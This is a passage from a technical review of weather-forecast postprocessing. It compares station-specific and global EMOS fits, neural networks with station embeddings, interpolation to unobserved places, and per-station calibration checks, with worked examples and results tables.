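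*Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* suggests terrain height or slope as predictors for rain as well. Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, give a network for 122 European stations the absolute difference between the station's height and the model terrain. This value is the same for a station 300 m above the model terrain and one 300 m below it, although they need opposite corrections. The network may recover some of the missing information from the station's altitude and coordinates, which it also receives, but a linear regression needs the signed difference.

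The benefit depends on how much of the variation in bias the predictor explains. The German temperature scores imply that bias varies between stations with a standard deviation of 0.81 °C, and that the other errors have a standard deviation of 1.60 °C. If height explained three quarters of the variance in bias, a shared fit would have an expected CRPS of 0.93 °C, compared with 1.01 °C without the height term and 0.90 °C with perfect station-specific corrections.

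Lakatos tested a longer list of predictors, 41 for temperature and 46 for wind speed, including other weather variables and each station's altitude and coordinates. Gradient boosting selected the useful ones. It starts with all coefficients at zero, repeatedly adjusts the one that improves the fit most, and stops early, so unhelpful predictors keep a coefficient of zero. For temperature, this lowered the CRPS of the global fit from 0.992 to 0.894 °C, while station-specific fits with boosting reached 0.782 °C. Altitude and coordinates do not show whether trees shelter a station's mast from the wind, and the gap for wind speed was larger, at 0.806 m/s for the global fit and 0.595 m/s for the station-specific fits.

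The station effect $u_s$ can represent such local influences. A weighted estimate draws it towards zero, as in the compromise between global and station-specific bias estimates, but the common value now depends on height. For a station with 10 independent days of data and errors with a standard deviation of 1.60 °C, the average error has a standard error of 0.51 °C. Drawing that average towards the network mean reduces the typical error of the estimate to 0.43 °C, and drawing it towards the value predicted from height reduces it to 0.32 °C.

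*Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* fits one Bayesian model whose coefficients vary by location. The model performed well against both global and station-specific EMOS at German stations.

A station's past bias can also be a predictor. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, include the mean bias and coverage of the raw ensemble at each station. With short records, the bias should come from a different period than the regression data. If both use the same days, a regression of the errors on the station averages has a slope of exactly 1, so it corrects for chance errors as if they were real bias.

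### Neural networks with station vectors

Rasp and Lerch replaced the linear equations of EMOS with a neural network that outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of a normal distribution. They trained the network on all stations together, minimising the same CRPS formula as EMOS.

The network also learns two numbers for each station, which machine learning researchers call an embedding. They start at random values, and the training adjusts them along with the other weights. In the simplest version, without a hidden layer, the outputs are weighted sums of the inputs:

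$$\mu=a+b\,\bar x+b'S+w_1v_{s1}+w_2v_{s2},\qquad \sigma=c+dS+d'\bar x+w_3v_{s1}+w_4v_{s2}.$$

The terms with $v_{s1}$ and $v_{s2}$ do not change from day to day, so they give each station its own intercepts for the centre and the width, while all stations share the same slopes. Longer vectors would not help such a network, because two numbers are enough to set two intercepts.

A hidden layer lets the station vector change the effect of other predictors. Each node in this layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and sets it to zero if it is negative. Suppose a node computes $\max(0,\,2q-1+v_s)$, where $q$ is the cloud cover, and adds the result to the temperature in °C. When cloud cover rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the forecast rises by 1.1 °C at a station with $v_s=0.5$ and does not change at one with $v_s=-1$. The same weights can therefore represent both a site that cools strongly on clear nights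 and one that does not.

Rasp and Lerch stopped training early, when the score on held-out data no longer improved, and averaged the outputs of ten networks with different random starting values. The mean CRPS for 48-hour temperature forecasts in 2016 was:

| Model | Trained on 2015 (°C) | Trained on 2007–2015 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared linear network, temperature only | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| – with extra predictors | 0.92 | 0.91 |
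| – with station vectors | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| – with both | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Shared network with hidden layer, extra predictors | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| – with station vectors as well | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Station-specific EMOS | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Station-specific EMOS with boosting | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Station-specific regression forest | 0.95 | 0.81 |

With one year of training data, station vectors alone improved the linear network by 10% and extra predictors alone by 9%, but the two together improved it by only 13%. The gains overlap because the extra predictors include station altitude, model terrain height and coordinates. To rank the predictors, Rasp and Lerch shuffled the values of one at a time and measured how much the CRPS rose. In the linear network without station vectors, station altitude and terrain height were the most important predictors after the forecast temperature. Adding station vectors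 made station altitude much less important.

The linear network with station vectors scored almost the same as station-specific EMOS, even though all stations shared the same slopes. Nearly all the benefit of separate coefficients in these data therefore came from the two intercepts. A separate slope for the ensemble spread would have helped little, because the spread's correlation with the forecast error was only 0.15.

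The most useful weather variables were solar radiation and humidity at about 1.5 km. Rasp and Lerch interpret the humidity as a stand-in for cloud cover. With a hidden layer, the network made more use of cloud cover and heat fluxes. The hidden layer did not help when temperature was the only weather input.

The full network was the best method at 66% of stations when trained on one year of data and at 74% when trained on nine years. It was significantly better than boosted station-specific EMOS at 30% of stations and significantly worse at no more than 2%.

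### Networks and station-specific EMOS for wind gusts

Schulz and Lerch compared eight methods of postprocessing wind gust forecasts at 175 German stations, up to 21 hours ahead. The forecasts came from a 20-member ensemble on a 2.8 km grid. The methods were trained on data from late 2010 to 2015 and tested on 2016. The strong EMOS baseline had separate coefficients for each station, lead time and month, estimated from that month and the months before and after it in all training years. The neural network for each lead time covered all stations and used station vectors, station characteristics and other weather variables as inputs.

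| Method | Mean CRPS (m/s) | Coverage (nominal 90.5%) | Interval width (m/s) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.33 | 47.9% | 2.85 | – |
| Station-specific EMOS | 0.95 | 92.5% | 5.94 | 19 |
| – with boosting | 0.88 | 91.0% | 5.24 | 510 |
| Station-specific regression forest | 0.87 | 91.4% | 5.41 | 282 |
| Shared network | 0.84 | 91.5% | 5.05 | 399 |

The network had a 12% lower CRPS than EMOS and 15% narrower intervals. It was significantly better than EMOS for 98% of the combinations of station and lead time, and significantly better than boosted EMOS for 84%. A second type of network, which models the quantiles directly instead of assuming a distribution, had the same CRPS. One of the networks was the best method at 162 stations. Boosted EMOS or the forest was best at the other 13, most of which are in mountains or on coasts. Plain EMOS was not the best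 method at any station.

Schulz and Lerch also tried a boosted EMOS model for all stations jointly, but it performed much worse than the station-specific version. Rasp and Lerch found the same for temperature. Neither joint EMOS model had station vectors.

### Benchmark results from 2026

Lakatos compares newer network types with EMOS at German stations. A graph neural network exchanges information between stations less than 50 km apart. A transformer compares every station with every other and learns how much weight each should get. The third network is similar to Rasp and Lerch's but has no station vectors. The mean CRPS at stations with training data was:

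| Method | Temperature, ensemble only (°C) | Temperature, extra predictors (°C) | Wind speed, ensemble only (m/s) | Wind speed, extra predictors (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station-specific EMOS | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.625 | 0.595 |
| Simple network | 1.006 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.604 |
| Graph network | 0.962 | 0.769 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Transformer | 1.002 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.574 |

When the only inputs were the ensemble mean and standard deviation, station-specific EMOS was clearly better than every network, although most of the networks trained on nine years of data. With extra predictors, the transformer was best for both variables. The same extra predictors improved the simple network's wind speed score by 29% and station-specific EMOS's by only 5%. Much of the network's gain therefore probably came from station information. Altitude and coordinates identify each of the 129 stations, so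 a flexible network can use them to learn a separate correction for each.

Lakatos got the best temperature forecasts by taking a weighted average of the forecast distributions from boosted station-specific EMOS and the transformer, choosing the weight by CRPS over the previous 60 days. This lowered the CRPS to 0.734 °C, 3% below the transformer alone and 14% below plain station-specific EMOS. Combining them evidently helped because the two methods make partly different errors.

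In *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors*, Buchner, Jobst and colleagues (2026) compared one network for 60 German stations with several methods fitted separately at each station. The network performed best, along with one of the separately fitted methods, a flexible copula model of how the two wind components and the predictors depend on each other. Both improved on EMOS for wind vectors.

*Self-attentive Transformer for Fast and Accurate Postprocessing of Temperature and Wind Speed* (2024) uses a different benchmark, a method that adjusts each ensemble member. It reports a CRPS 16.5% better than the raw ensemble for temperature and 10% better for 10-metre wind, but these figures do not show how the transformer compares with station-specific EMOS. In Lakatos's data, plain station-specific EMOS improved on the raw temperature forecasts by 25%, but those forecasts were on a coarser grid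 and had more local error to remove.

### The gain from sharing and the gain from extra predictors

Comparing a network with plain EMOS mixes two changes, because the network has more predictors and also learns from all stations. Boosted station-specific EMOS has the extra weather predictors without the sharing, so it separates the two:

| Variable and study | Plain EMOS | Boosted EMOS | Shared network | Gain from extra predictors | Further gain from network |
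|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 1 year, Rasp and Lerch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 6% | 4% |
| Temperature, 9 years, Rasp and Lerch | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 11% | 3% |
| Wind gusts, Schulz and Lerch | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 7% | 5% |
| Temperature, Lakatos | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.760 | 9% | 3% |
| Wind speed, Lakatos | 0.625 | 0.595 | 0.574 | 5% | 4% |

Scores are in °C or m/s, both EMOS versions are station-specific, and Lakatos's network is the transformer. Extra predictors account for more than half of the improvement in every row. These shares are approximate because the two EMOS versions also differ in other ways. For example, Lakatos trained plain EMOS for wind speed on 60 days of data and the boosted version on nine years.

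Only a model that was both shared and nonlinear did better than boosted station-specific EMOS in Rasp and Lerch's data. Without extra predictors, sharing did not help, as the linear network with station vectors scored 0.91 °C and station-specific EMOS 0.90 °C. With extra predictors, the shared linear network was worse than boosted station-specific EMOS. Station-specific forests, which are nonlinear but not shared, scored about the same as boosted EMOS when they had several years of data. The combination probably helps because one station has too few cases to show how cloud, radiation and wind interact, while hundreds of stations together have enough.

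Using every ensemble member as an input seems to add little. Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks*, built networks that process the whole ensemble and found that a few of its properties contain most of the useful information. The shape of the forecast distribution can matter too. Jobst (2024), in *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, combined standardised anomalies with a mixture of several distributions at 280 German stations. The mixture alone was slightly better than a single distribution. With boosting and extra predictors, it was significantly better than all other versions, including a single distribution with boosting.

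### When plain EMOS remains preferable

If forecasts of other weather variables are unavailable, station-specific EMOS is the better choice at stations with an adequate record. It performed as well as the network with station vectors and clearly better than the networks without them.

A short archive also favours EMOS. Kocsis and Baran could fit it station by station with only five months of forecasts. Baran and Mihalina point out that more complex neural networks need more training data. Rasp and Lerch's regression forest illustrates the risk. With one year of data, it scored 0.95 °C, worse than plain EMOS at 0.90 °C. Their neural network did well with one year of data, but it had about 180,000 cases from 537 stations. Twenty stations would supply fewer than 7,500 cases in a year.

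Weather model upgrades are another reason for caution. EMOS depends on forecasts of one variable, and its intercept can be re-estimated from a few weeks of new data. A network with 40 predictors can become less accurate when any of the important ones changes, such as when a new cloud scheme alters the radiation forecasts. Rasp and Lerch found no benefit from updating their network daily, but they expect updates to matter more in operations, where model versions change often.

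When several years of data and other weather variables are available, the argument for plain EMOS is its simplicity. Each station has four coefficients, so an implausible slope or a variance coefficient stuck at zero is easy to see. Boosted station-specific EMOS is a compromise that provides more than half of the improvement and keeps each station's errors separate, but in the gust study it took longer to train than the network.

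## Forecasts for places without a station record

Most farms, roads and building sites have no weather station. The ensemble still provides forecasts for them, which a global fit can correct because its coefficients apply throughout its domain. A station-specific fit has no coefficients for these places, and a neural network with station vectors has no vectors for them. Using standardised anomalies there requires first interpolating the climate curves.

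In the German test by Lakatos, copying the coefficients of one similar station gave worse forecasts than the global fit. Other methods combine information from many stations. Researchers test these methods by leaving some stations out of the fit and using those stations' observations only to score the forecasts.

### Interpolating bias and variance between stations

Kleiber, Raftery and colleagues tested two methods for the Pacific Northwest in *Locally Calibrated Probabilistic Temperature Forecasting Using Geostatistical Model Averaging* (2011). Both extend Bayesian model averaging, which here takes a weighted average of normal distributions centered on the bias-corrected ensemble members. The global version uses the same biases and variance at every location.

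Geostatistical model averaging lets both vary from place to place:

1. At each station, calculate every member's average error over the last 25 days, and the variance of the errors.
2. Model how the similarity of two stations' biases depends on their distance and height difference. Do the same for the logarithm of the variance.
3. Use this model to estimate the biases and the variance at the new place from those at the stations.
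4. Estimate the member weights, and one factor that rescales all variances, from the pooled data.

For two different places a horizontal distance $D$ and a height difference $H$ apart, the model gives the biases a covariance of

$$\kappa^2\exp\Big(-\frac{D}{\ell_D}-\frac{H}{\ell_H}\Big).$$

The variance at a single station is $\kappa^2+\nu^2$. The extra term $\nu^2$, called the nugget, covers measurement error and differences too local for neighbouring stations to reveal. If $\Sigma$ contains the covariances between all stations, and $\mathbf c$ those between the new place and each station, the estimated bias at the new place is

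$$\hat a_0=\hat\mu+\mathbf c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\hat{\mathbf a}-\hat\mu\mathbf 1),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf a}$ lists the station biases, $\hat\mu$ is the regional mean and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Statisticians call this kind of interpolation kriging.

For one of the eight members, Kleiber and colleagues estimated $\kappa^2=3.36$ °C², $\nu^2=0.48$ °C², $\ell_D=307$ km and $\ell_H=2{,}159$ m. If the only station were 50 km from the new place and at the same height, its weight would be $3.36\,e^{-50/307}/3.84=0.74$. If that station's bias were 2 °C below the regional mean, the estimated bias at the new place would be 1.5 °C below the mean. If the new place were 1,000 m higher, the weight would fall to 0.47 and the difference to 0.9 °C. Far from any station, the estimate approaches the regional mean.

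The nugget also contains sampling error. The typical error variance at a station was about 5.9 °C², so if the days are independent, a 25-day average has a sampling variance of 0.24 °C², which is half of the nugget. Kriging smooths out some of this noise, whereas copying the nearest station's bias would keep it.

### Using similar stations nearby

The other method, local Bayesian model averaging, selects past forecast errors instead of interpolating biases. For each grid point, it takes recent errors from stations within a set radius that have a similar elevation and the same type of land use, such as forest or grassland. It uses only errors from forecasts close to today's value. If today's forecast is 20 °C, for example, it might use forecasts between 18 and 22 °C. It then fits a separate model to these errors at each grid point and interpolates the coefficients to the desired location.

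Kleiber and colleagues used the global model at grid points that had fewer than eight suitable stations with 11 similar forecasts each.

The test covered 48-hour forecasts for 2006 at 100 held-out stations. The sparse training network had 194 land stations that had reported on at least 90% of days. The dense network had 1,720 stations, including 263 on water, without that reporting requirement. The coverage and width in the table are for the 80% interval with the sparse network.

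| Method | CRPS, sparse network (°C) | CRPS, dense network (°C) | Coverage | Interval width (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.603 | 1.603 | – | – |
| Global | 1.350 | 1.356 | 80.6% | 5.92 |
| Interpolated bias and variance | 1.326 | 1.333 | 77.2% | 5.45 |
| Similar stations nearby | 1.377 | 1.375 | 70.0% | 4.77 |

Interpolation improved on the global model by a little under 2% with either network. The difference is small but eight times its standard error. With the sparse network, interpolation had the best score at 47 stations and the global model at 42, so the local correction gave no benefit at many places.

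Adding about 1,500 stations did not improve the interpolated forecasts. The additional records were less complete and perhaps less accurate, while the test stations all came from the reliable group.

The similar-station method had the worst score of the three, mainly because its intervals were too narrow. Its search radius and other limits were chosen to minimise the error of the central forecast, which does not depend on interval width. The method was available at only 85 of the 100 test stations with the sparse network, but at 99 with the dense one.

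Land use helps the similar-station method only if the map has the right type for the site itself. Roberts Field in Oregon is grassland, and the method chose eight grassland stations within 280 m of the site's height. It had the best CRPS there, at 1.274 °C compared with 1.289 °C for interpolation. Peony Creek in Washington is in a forest, but the nearest grid point counts as grassland, so the method chose grassland stations. Its CRPS was 1.400 °C, worse than 1.339 °C for the global model and 1.283 °C for interpolation.

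### A wind model that uses a map of average wind

Wind speed is harder to interpolate because it can differ greatly between a ridge and the valley next to it. Scheuerer and Möller fitted an intercept, a slope and an error variance at each German station. The intercepts varied smoothly across the northern plain but erratically in the mountains, and the slopes were even more erratic. The intercept and slope also compensate for each other, so a high intercept can mean either a windy site or a poor forecast.

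They therefore interpolated the corrected forecast itself. Each day, they calculated the centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the forecast distribution at every station, then used kriging to estimate $\mu$ and $\log\sigma$ elsewhere. They compared four versions:

- The simplest makes the similarity of two places depend only on the distance between them.
- A more flexible version also estimates how quickly similarity declines with distance.
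- A scaled version relates $\mu$ and $\log\sigma$ to the annual mean wind speed at each place.
- The most detailed version also treats places with different annual means as further apart.

The annual means came from a map with a 200 m grid. Suppose the stations around a ridge have an annual mean of 4 m/s and a corrected forecast of 6 m/s today, and the ridge has an annual mean of 8 m/s. Interpolation by distance alone would give the ridge a forecast of 6 m/s, but scaling by the annual means raises it to 12 m/s.

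Interpolation adds uncertainty, so the final forecast variance is the interpolated variance plus the variance of the interpolation error in $\mu$. On an example day in January 2012, these two variances were about equal. When they are equal, the forecast standard deviation is 41% larger than it would be without interpolation error, and so is the expected CRPS for a normal distribution.

Scheuerer and Möller drew ten random samples of 50 test stations from the 286 in their data and scored forecasts for 2012. The two versions based only on distance performed poorly. Scaling by the annual mean clearly improved the scores, and the most detailed version scored best, although forecasts fitted to a station's own record were still better. Interpolation reduced most local biases but did not remove all of them. With the added variance, the forecast width was adequate at almost all test stations.

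The test may be slightly too favourable, because the wind map uses measurements from 218 German stations, probably including some of the test stations. The annual mean would be less certain for a ridge without measurements.

Interpolation also spreads errors in the station data to the surrounding area. Scheuerer and Möller left out the station at Berlin Alexanderplatz because its wind speeds suggested that the instrument was at the top of the television tower instead of 10 m above the ground. In a station-specific fit, such a record affects only one station, but interpolating it would have raised the forecasts for much of the city.

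### Assigning a place to a station cluster

Semi-local fits offer a simpler solution that needs no map or model of spatial similarity. Clusters based on observed winds and forecast errors work well at stations, but an unobserved place has neither. *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models* therefore uses forecasts to find the right cluster:

1. Sort the stations into clusters and estimate one set of EMOS coefficients for each cluster.
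2. Describe each station by its forecasts over the training window. With four values a day (the high-resolution run, the unperturbed run, and the mean and standard deviation of the other members), a 60-day window gives 240 numbers.
3. Average these descriptions within each cluster.
4. Describe the unobserved place in the same way and find the cluster with the closest average.
5. Apply that cluster's coefficients to the forecast for the place.

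The test used ECMWF wind speed forecasts for 1 to 10 days ahead at 674 stations in Europe, Asia and Australia. Of these, 506 chosen at random supplied the training data, and the other 168 were treated as unobserved places. The test covered May 2020 to April 2023 and used 20 clusters and a 60-day window.

Clusters formed from the forecasts alone worked best at the held-out stations, where their CRPS was 2.3% to 6% lower than that of the global fit. Clusters formed from observed winds and errors did much better at the training stations but significantly worse at the held-out ones. Copying the coefficients of the most similar station gave the worst CRPS of all the EMOS versions, though it still beat the raw ensemble.

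This reversal probably occurs because a sheltered site and an exposed one can have nearly the same forecasts but very different errors. Clusters based on errors separate the two sites, but the forecasts do not show which cluster a new place belongs to. Choosing the wrong cluster can do more harm than using coefficients that suit both sites moderately well.

Matching places by geographical distance worked worse than matching them by forecasts for every clustered fit at all lead times. Matching by distance was slightly better for copying coefficients from a single station at short lead times, but that method still performed worse than the forecast-based clusters.

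Calibration was poor everywhere. The 96.2% intervals from the global fit and the forecast-based clusters covered only about 74% of observations at the training stations, and about 4 percentage points fewer at the held-out stations. Coverage was much lower with copied coefficients or error-based clusters, and after about a week it fell below that of the raw ensemble.

Unlike kriging, the cluster method does not widen the forecast to allow for the uncertainty of applying coefficients to a new place. A forecaster can estimate this uncertainty by leaving out each training station in turn. If the squared errors at the left-out stations average 4.0 m²/s² and the forecast variance averages 3.2 m²/s², adding 0.8 to the constant $c$ makes the two match. (For low wind speeds, the calculation should use the variance after truncation at zero.)

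The 2.3% to 6% improvement comes from one random division of the stations. Its confidence intervals account for variation between days but not for the choice of stations, so another station network could give a different result. In Lakatos's German data, no method was best for every variable and measure. Altitude information improved temperature forecasts for places without observations.

### Training on gridded analyses

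EMOS can also be fitted to an analysis instead of station observations. An analysis estimates past weather on a grid by combining observations with short model forecasts, and a reanalysis does this for many past years with a single model version. Every grid point then has a complete record, so EMOS can have separate coefficients at each one.

*Grid- versus station-based postprocessing of ensemble temperature forecasts* (Feldmann, Richardson and Gneiting, 2019) compared this approach with training on station data. The study used ECMWF's 50-member ensemble and tested forecasts from November 2016 to December 2017. EMOS improved on the raw forecasts at all lead times with both kinds of data, but the relative improvement was greater at stations.

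The comparison in *Aspects of Spatial Postprocessing for Global Temperature Forecasts* (Feldmann, 2022) paired each of 9,103 stations with a nearby grid point, on land for land stations and at sea for sea stations where possible. For forecasts one day ahead, EMOS lowered the mean CRPS by 36% at the grid points, from 1.03 to 0.66 °C, and by about 43% at the stations, from about 1.7 to 0.97 °C.

Feldmann attributes the 0.37 °C improvement at the grid points to correcting model errors. The improvement at the stations was about 0.36 °C larger, and she attributes this extra improvement to the difference between a grid box and a single point. At 15 days, the improvement at the grid points was 0.08 °C and the extra improvement at the stations was 0.21 °C, so the difference between box and point accounted for nearly three quarters of the total improvement at the stations.

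Each fit was scored against the kind of data used to train it, and a grid-box average is easier to forecast than the temperature at one spot. The lower CRPS at the grid points therefore does not show that analyses are better training data. The comparison did not include station forecasts made with coefficients fitted to the analysis.

Such coefficients would not correct most of the local error. Suppose a valley site lies 300 m below the model terrain. With a lapse rate of 5.5 °C per kilometre, the raw forecast is 1.65 °C too cold. An analysis on the same terrain has the same height error, so EMOS would not correct this bias. The forecast width would also be too small for a single site, because it would suit a grid-box average. A height adjustment removes the cold bias, but station data are needed to estimate how much wider the forecast should be.

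An analysis may also share errors with the forecast model, particularly where observations are few. Over the oceans, three-day forecasts from EMOS trained on the reanalysis were slightly worse than those from the raw ensemble.

Fitting separate coefficients at every grid point has the same sampling problem as fitting them at every station. In another experiment with the reanalysis, Feldmann found that using only a grid point's own record worked best up to about five days ahead. At longer lead times, adding data from neighbouring points improved the forecasts, and beyond 14 days the raw ensemble was better than any EMOS version.

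Forecasters in France use both approaches. Taillardat and Mestre, in *From research to applications*, describe a system that corrects temperature forecasts at stations and then interpolates the results to a grid. It corrects hourly rainfall forecasts directly on the grid.

### Newly opened stations

The first forecasts for a new station can come from the methods used for unobserved places, which are a global fit, a forecast-based cluster or interpolation between stations. Once the station has some data, the weighted compromise for short records applies, with the bias estimated by one of these methods replacing the network average. $\tau$ is then the typical error of that estimate.

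Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.7 °C, the daily errors have a standard deviation of 1.6 °C, and correlation between days means that three days contain as much information as one independent day. The weight of the station's own data and the typical errors of the estimated bias are then:

| Days of data | Weight of own data | Error using own data only (°C) | Error of weighted estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
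| 0 | 0 | – | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 365 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

After a week, the station's own average is still less accurate than the starting estimate, but including it already improves the weighted estimate. The station's average and the starting estimate are about equally accurate after 16 days. The forecast variance should include the remaining error in the bias estimate, so the forecast standard deviation starts at 1.75 °C and falls to 1.62 °C after 90 days.

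A station's errors from one season can be misleading in the next, so it is better to average their differences from the interpolated bias than to average the errors themselves. If a station's winter errors average −1.8 °C and the interpolated bias is −1.0 °C, the difference is −0.8 °C, which a weight of 0.66 reduces to −0.53 °C. When the interpolated bias rises to +0.5 °C in summer, the station's estimated bias becomes −0.03 °C, whereas using the average of its winter errors would still give −1.8 °C.

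At a new station, the slope and variance coefficients should come from the cluster or global fit at first. The clustering study roughly indicates when to switch to a fully station-specific fit, although it varied the training window at established stations and did not follow new ones. With 30 days of training data, clusters based on observed winds and errors outperformed station-specific fits at lead times beyond three days. With 60 days, they did so only beyond seven days, and with 90 days the station-specific fit was best at all ten lead times. A new wind station could therefore switch after about a month for forecasts up to three days ahead and after about three months for longer lead times.

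Once a station has a few weeks of observations, it can also move from a forecast-based cluster to one based on its observed weather and errors. Where a permanent station is too expensive, a temporary one may be enough. In the temperature example, 30 days of measurements reduce the typical error in the bias from 0.70 to 0.41 °C. The correction remains useful after the station is removed, until the site or the weather model changes.

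## Checking a fit station by station

A histogram pooled over all stations can be almost flat even though the forecasts are wrong at every one of them. This happens in the three-station example, where the global fit leaves biases of +2, 0 and −2 °C, the errors at each station have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and every forecast has a standard deviation of 2.22 °C.

### How errors cancel in a pooled histogram

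The central 66.7% interval of a normal distribution extends 0.967 standard deviations either side of its centre, which is 2.145 °C here. At a station with a remaining bias of $\beta$, the share of observations inside the interval is

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{2.145+\beta}{1.5}\Big)-\Phi\Big(\frac{-2.145+\beta}{1.5}\Big).$$

At the unbiased station this is $\Phi(1.430)-\Phi(-1.430)=0.9236-0.0764=0.847$. For a bias of +2 °C it is $\Phi(2.763)-\Phi(-0.097)=0.9971-0.4615=0.536$, and by symmetry a bias of −2 °C gives the same value. The average over the three stations is 0.640.

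Pooled coverage is 64%, less than 3 percentage points below nominal, but coverage is 18 points too high at one station and 13 points too low at each of the other two. Minimum CRPS estimation gives slightly wider forecasts (2.30 °C). Coverage is then 86%, 56% and 56% at the three stations, and pooled coverage is 66%, almost exactly nominal.

The PIT histogram has the same weakness. With five bins, each should contain 20% of the observations:

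| Station | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 2 °C too high | 53.6% | 29.6% | 12.5% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Unbiased | 10.7% | 24.7% | 29.2% | 24.7% | 10.7% |
| Forecasts 2 °C too low | 0.5% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 29.6% | 53.6% |
| Pooled | 21.6% | 19.4% | 18.1% | 19.4% | 21.6% |

Someone who saw only the pooled row would conclude that the forecasts are slightly underdispersed and widen them. That would make the forecasts worse at the unbiased station, where they are already too wide.

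An example by Thomas Hamill comes even closer to a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulated it in their 2007 study of calibration. A head forecaster assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. The true distribution has a standard deviation of 1. One student's forecasts are 0.5 too high, another's are 0.5 too low, and the third's are unbiased but 30% too wide. The cumulative distribution of the PIT values differs from that of a calibrated forecast by at most 0.0032. Gneiting and colleagues call forecasts completely calibrated only if every subsequence is calibrated, and the forecasts for one station are one such subsequence.

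Real forecasts show the same contrast. In the Pacific Northwest test at held-out temperature stations, the global model had better pooled coverage than the model with interpolated bias and variance, but the interpolated model had the flatter PIT histogram at about two thirds of the stations.

### Apparent skill from pooling different climates

Pooling can also make useless forecasts look skilful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather. Each island's daily temperatures come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with mean $\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other. The forecast for each island is an ensemble of 100 random draws from that island's distribution.

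If $\alpha=1$, the probability that the temperature exceeds zero is 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the forecasts of this event have a Brier score of about 0.135. The usual reference forecast, the event's frequency over all the data, is 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. The skill score is therefore $1-0.135/0.25=0.46$, although the forecasts contain no information about the day's weather. It rises as the difference between the two climates grows. If each island's own frequency is used as its reference, the skill score is zero.

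Their other island example shows that pooling can weight stations unequally. The event is now a temperature above 2, and the score is the equitable threat score, which is 0 for random yes-or-no forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. One island has random forecasts and a score of about zero. The other has good forecasts, a score of 0.53 and a much more variable climate, so the event is common there. The pooled score is 0.50, well above the two islands' average of 0.27, because more than 98% of the correctly forecast events come from the island with good forecasts.

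Hamill and Juras found an effect of similar size in 25 winters of US rainfall forecasts. The pooled equitable threat score for more than 5 mm of rain in a day was about 0.415. When they sorted the grid points into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group separately and took the weighted average, the score was about 0.28.

A skill score relative to the raw ensemble avoids the reference problem, because the raw forecast already differs between stations, but the weighting problem remains. Suppose EMOS lowers the CRPS from 3.0 to 1.5 °C at a mountain station and raises it from 1.0 to 1.05 °C at a lowland one. The pooled skill score is $1-2.55/4=0.36$ and the average of the two stations' scores is 0.23. Both are positive, even though the lowland station's score is −0.05.

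Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group of places with similar climates separately, or defining the event relative to the local climate, such as a temperature above the station's 90th percentile. They also suggest checking that the software gives a forecast of the local climatology a skill score of zero.

### Separate days for fitting, choosing and testing

Schulz and Lerch fitted their candidate wind gust models to data from 2010–2014, chose between versions of each model by their scores in 2015, refitted the chosen versions to 2010–2015, and used 2016 only for the final comparison. Without the separate 2015 data, the choice of training window or number of clusters would depend on the test days.

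A rolling window keeps training and test days separate without a further split, as long as it contains only observations available when the forecast started. For a 48-hour forecast, the most recent usable training case is the forecast that started two days earlier. The global and station-specific fits should be scored on the same station-days, because otherwise a fit can score better by producing no forecast in difficult cases.

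If coverage is nominal on the training days but too low on the test days, the fit is probably adapting to noise. For the 30-day record with two coefficients for the centre, the forecast standard deviation is about 6% too small for new data, so a nominal 66.7% interval covers about 63% of new observations. This shortfall is hard to detect at one station, because even with 365 independent days the coverage has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. But overfitting narrows the intervals at almost every station, so coverage pooled across stations is a more sensitive check for it.

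### Scores, histograms and maps for each station

The basic results for each station are the mean CRPS, the skill score relative to the raw ensemble, the bias, the coverage, the interval width and a PIT histogram. With hundreds of stations, nobody can inspect every histogram carefully, so a numerical summary of each helps find the worst ones.

The reliability index, which adds up the deviations from a flat histogram, is one candidate. In the three-station example with five bins, it is 0.06 for the pooled histogram, 0.37 for the unbiased station and 0.86 for each of the others. Chance alone also produces a positive index. With $I$ bins and $n$ independent days, a perfectly calibrated forecast has an average index of about

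$$\sqrt{\frac{2(I-1)}{\pi n}},$$

which is 0.14 for ten bins and 300 days, and 0.09 for five bins. Five or six bins are therefore enough for a single station with a year of data. Indices are comparable only between stations with the same number of bins and similar numbers of days.

The index does not distinguish bias from a wrong width. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) summarises a station's histogram by the mean absolute distance of its PIT values from 0.5. This distance should be 0.25 and is smaller when forecasts are too wide. The distance and the mean PIT value, which should be 0.5, together separate the cases in the example. The unbiased station has a mean of 0.5 and a distance of 0.19, so its forecasts are too wide. The station with forecasts 2 °C too high has a mean of 0.23, which points first to bias.

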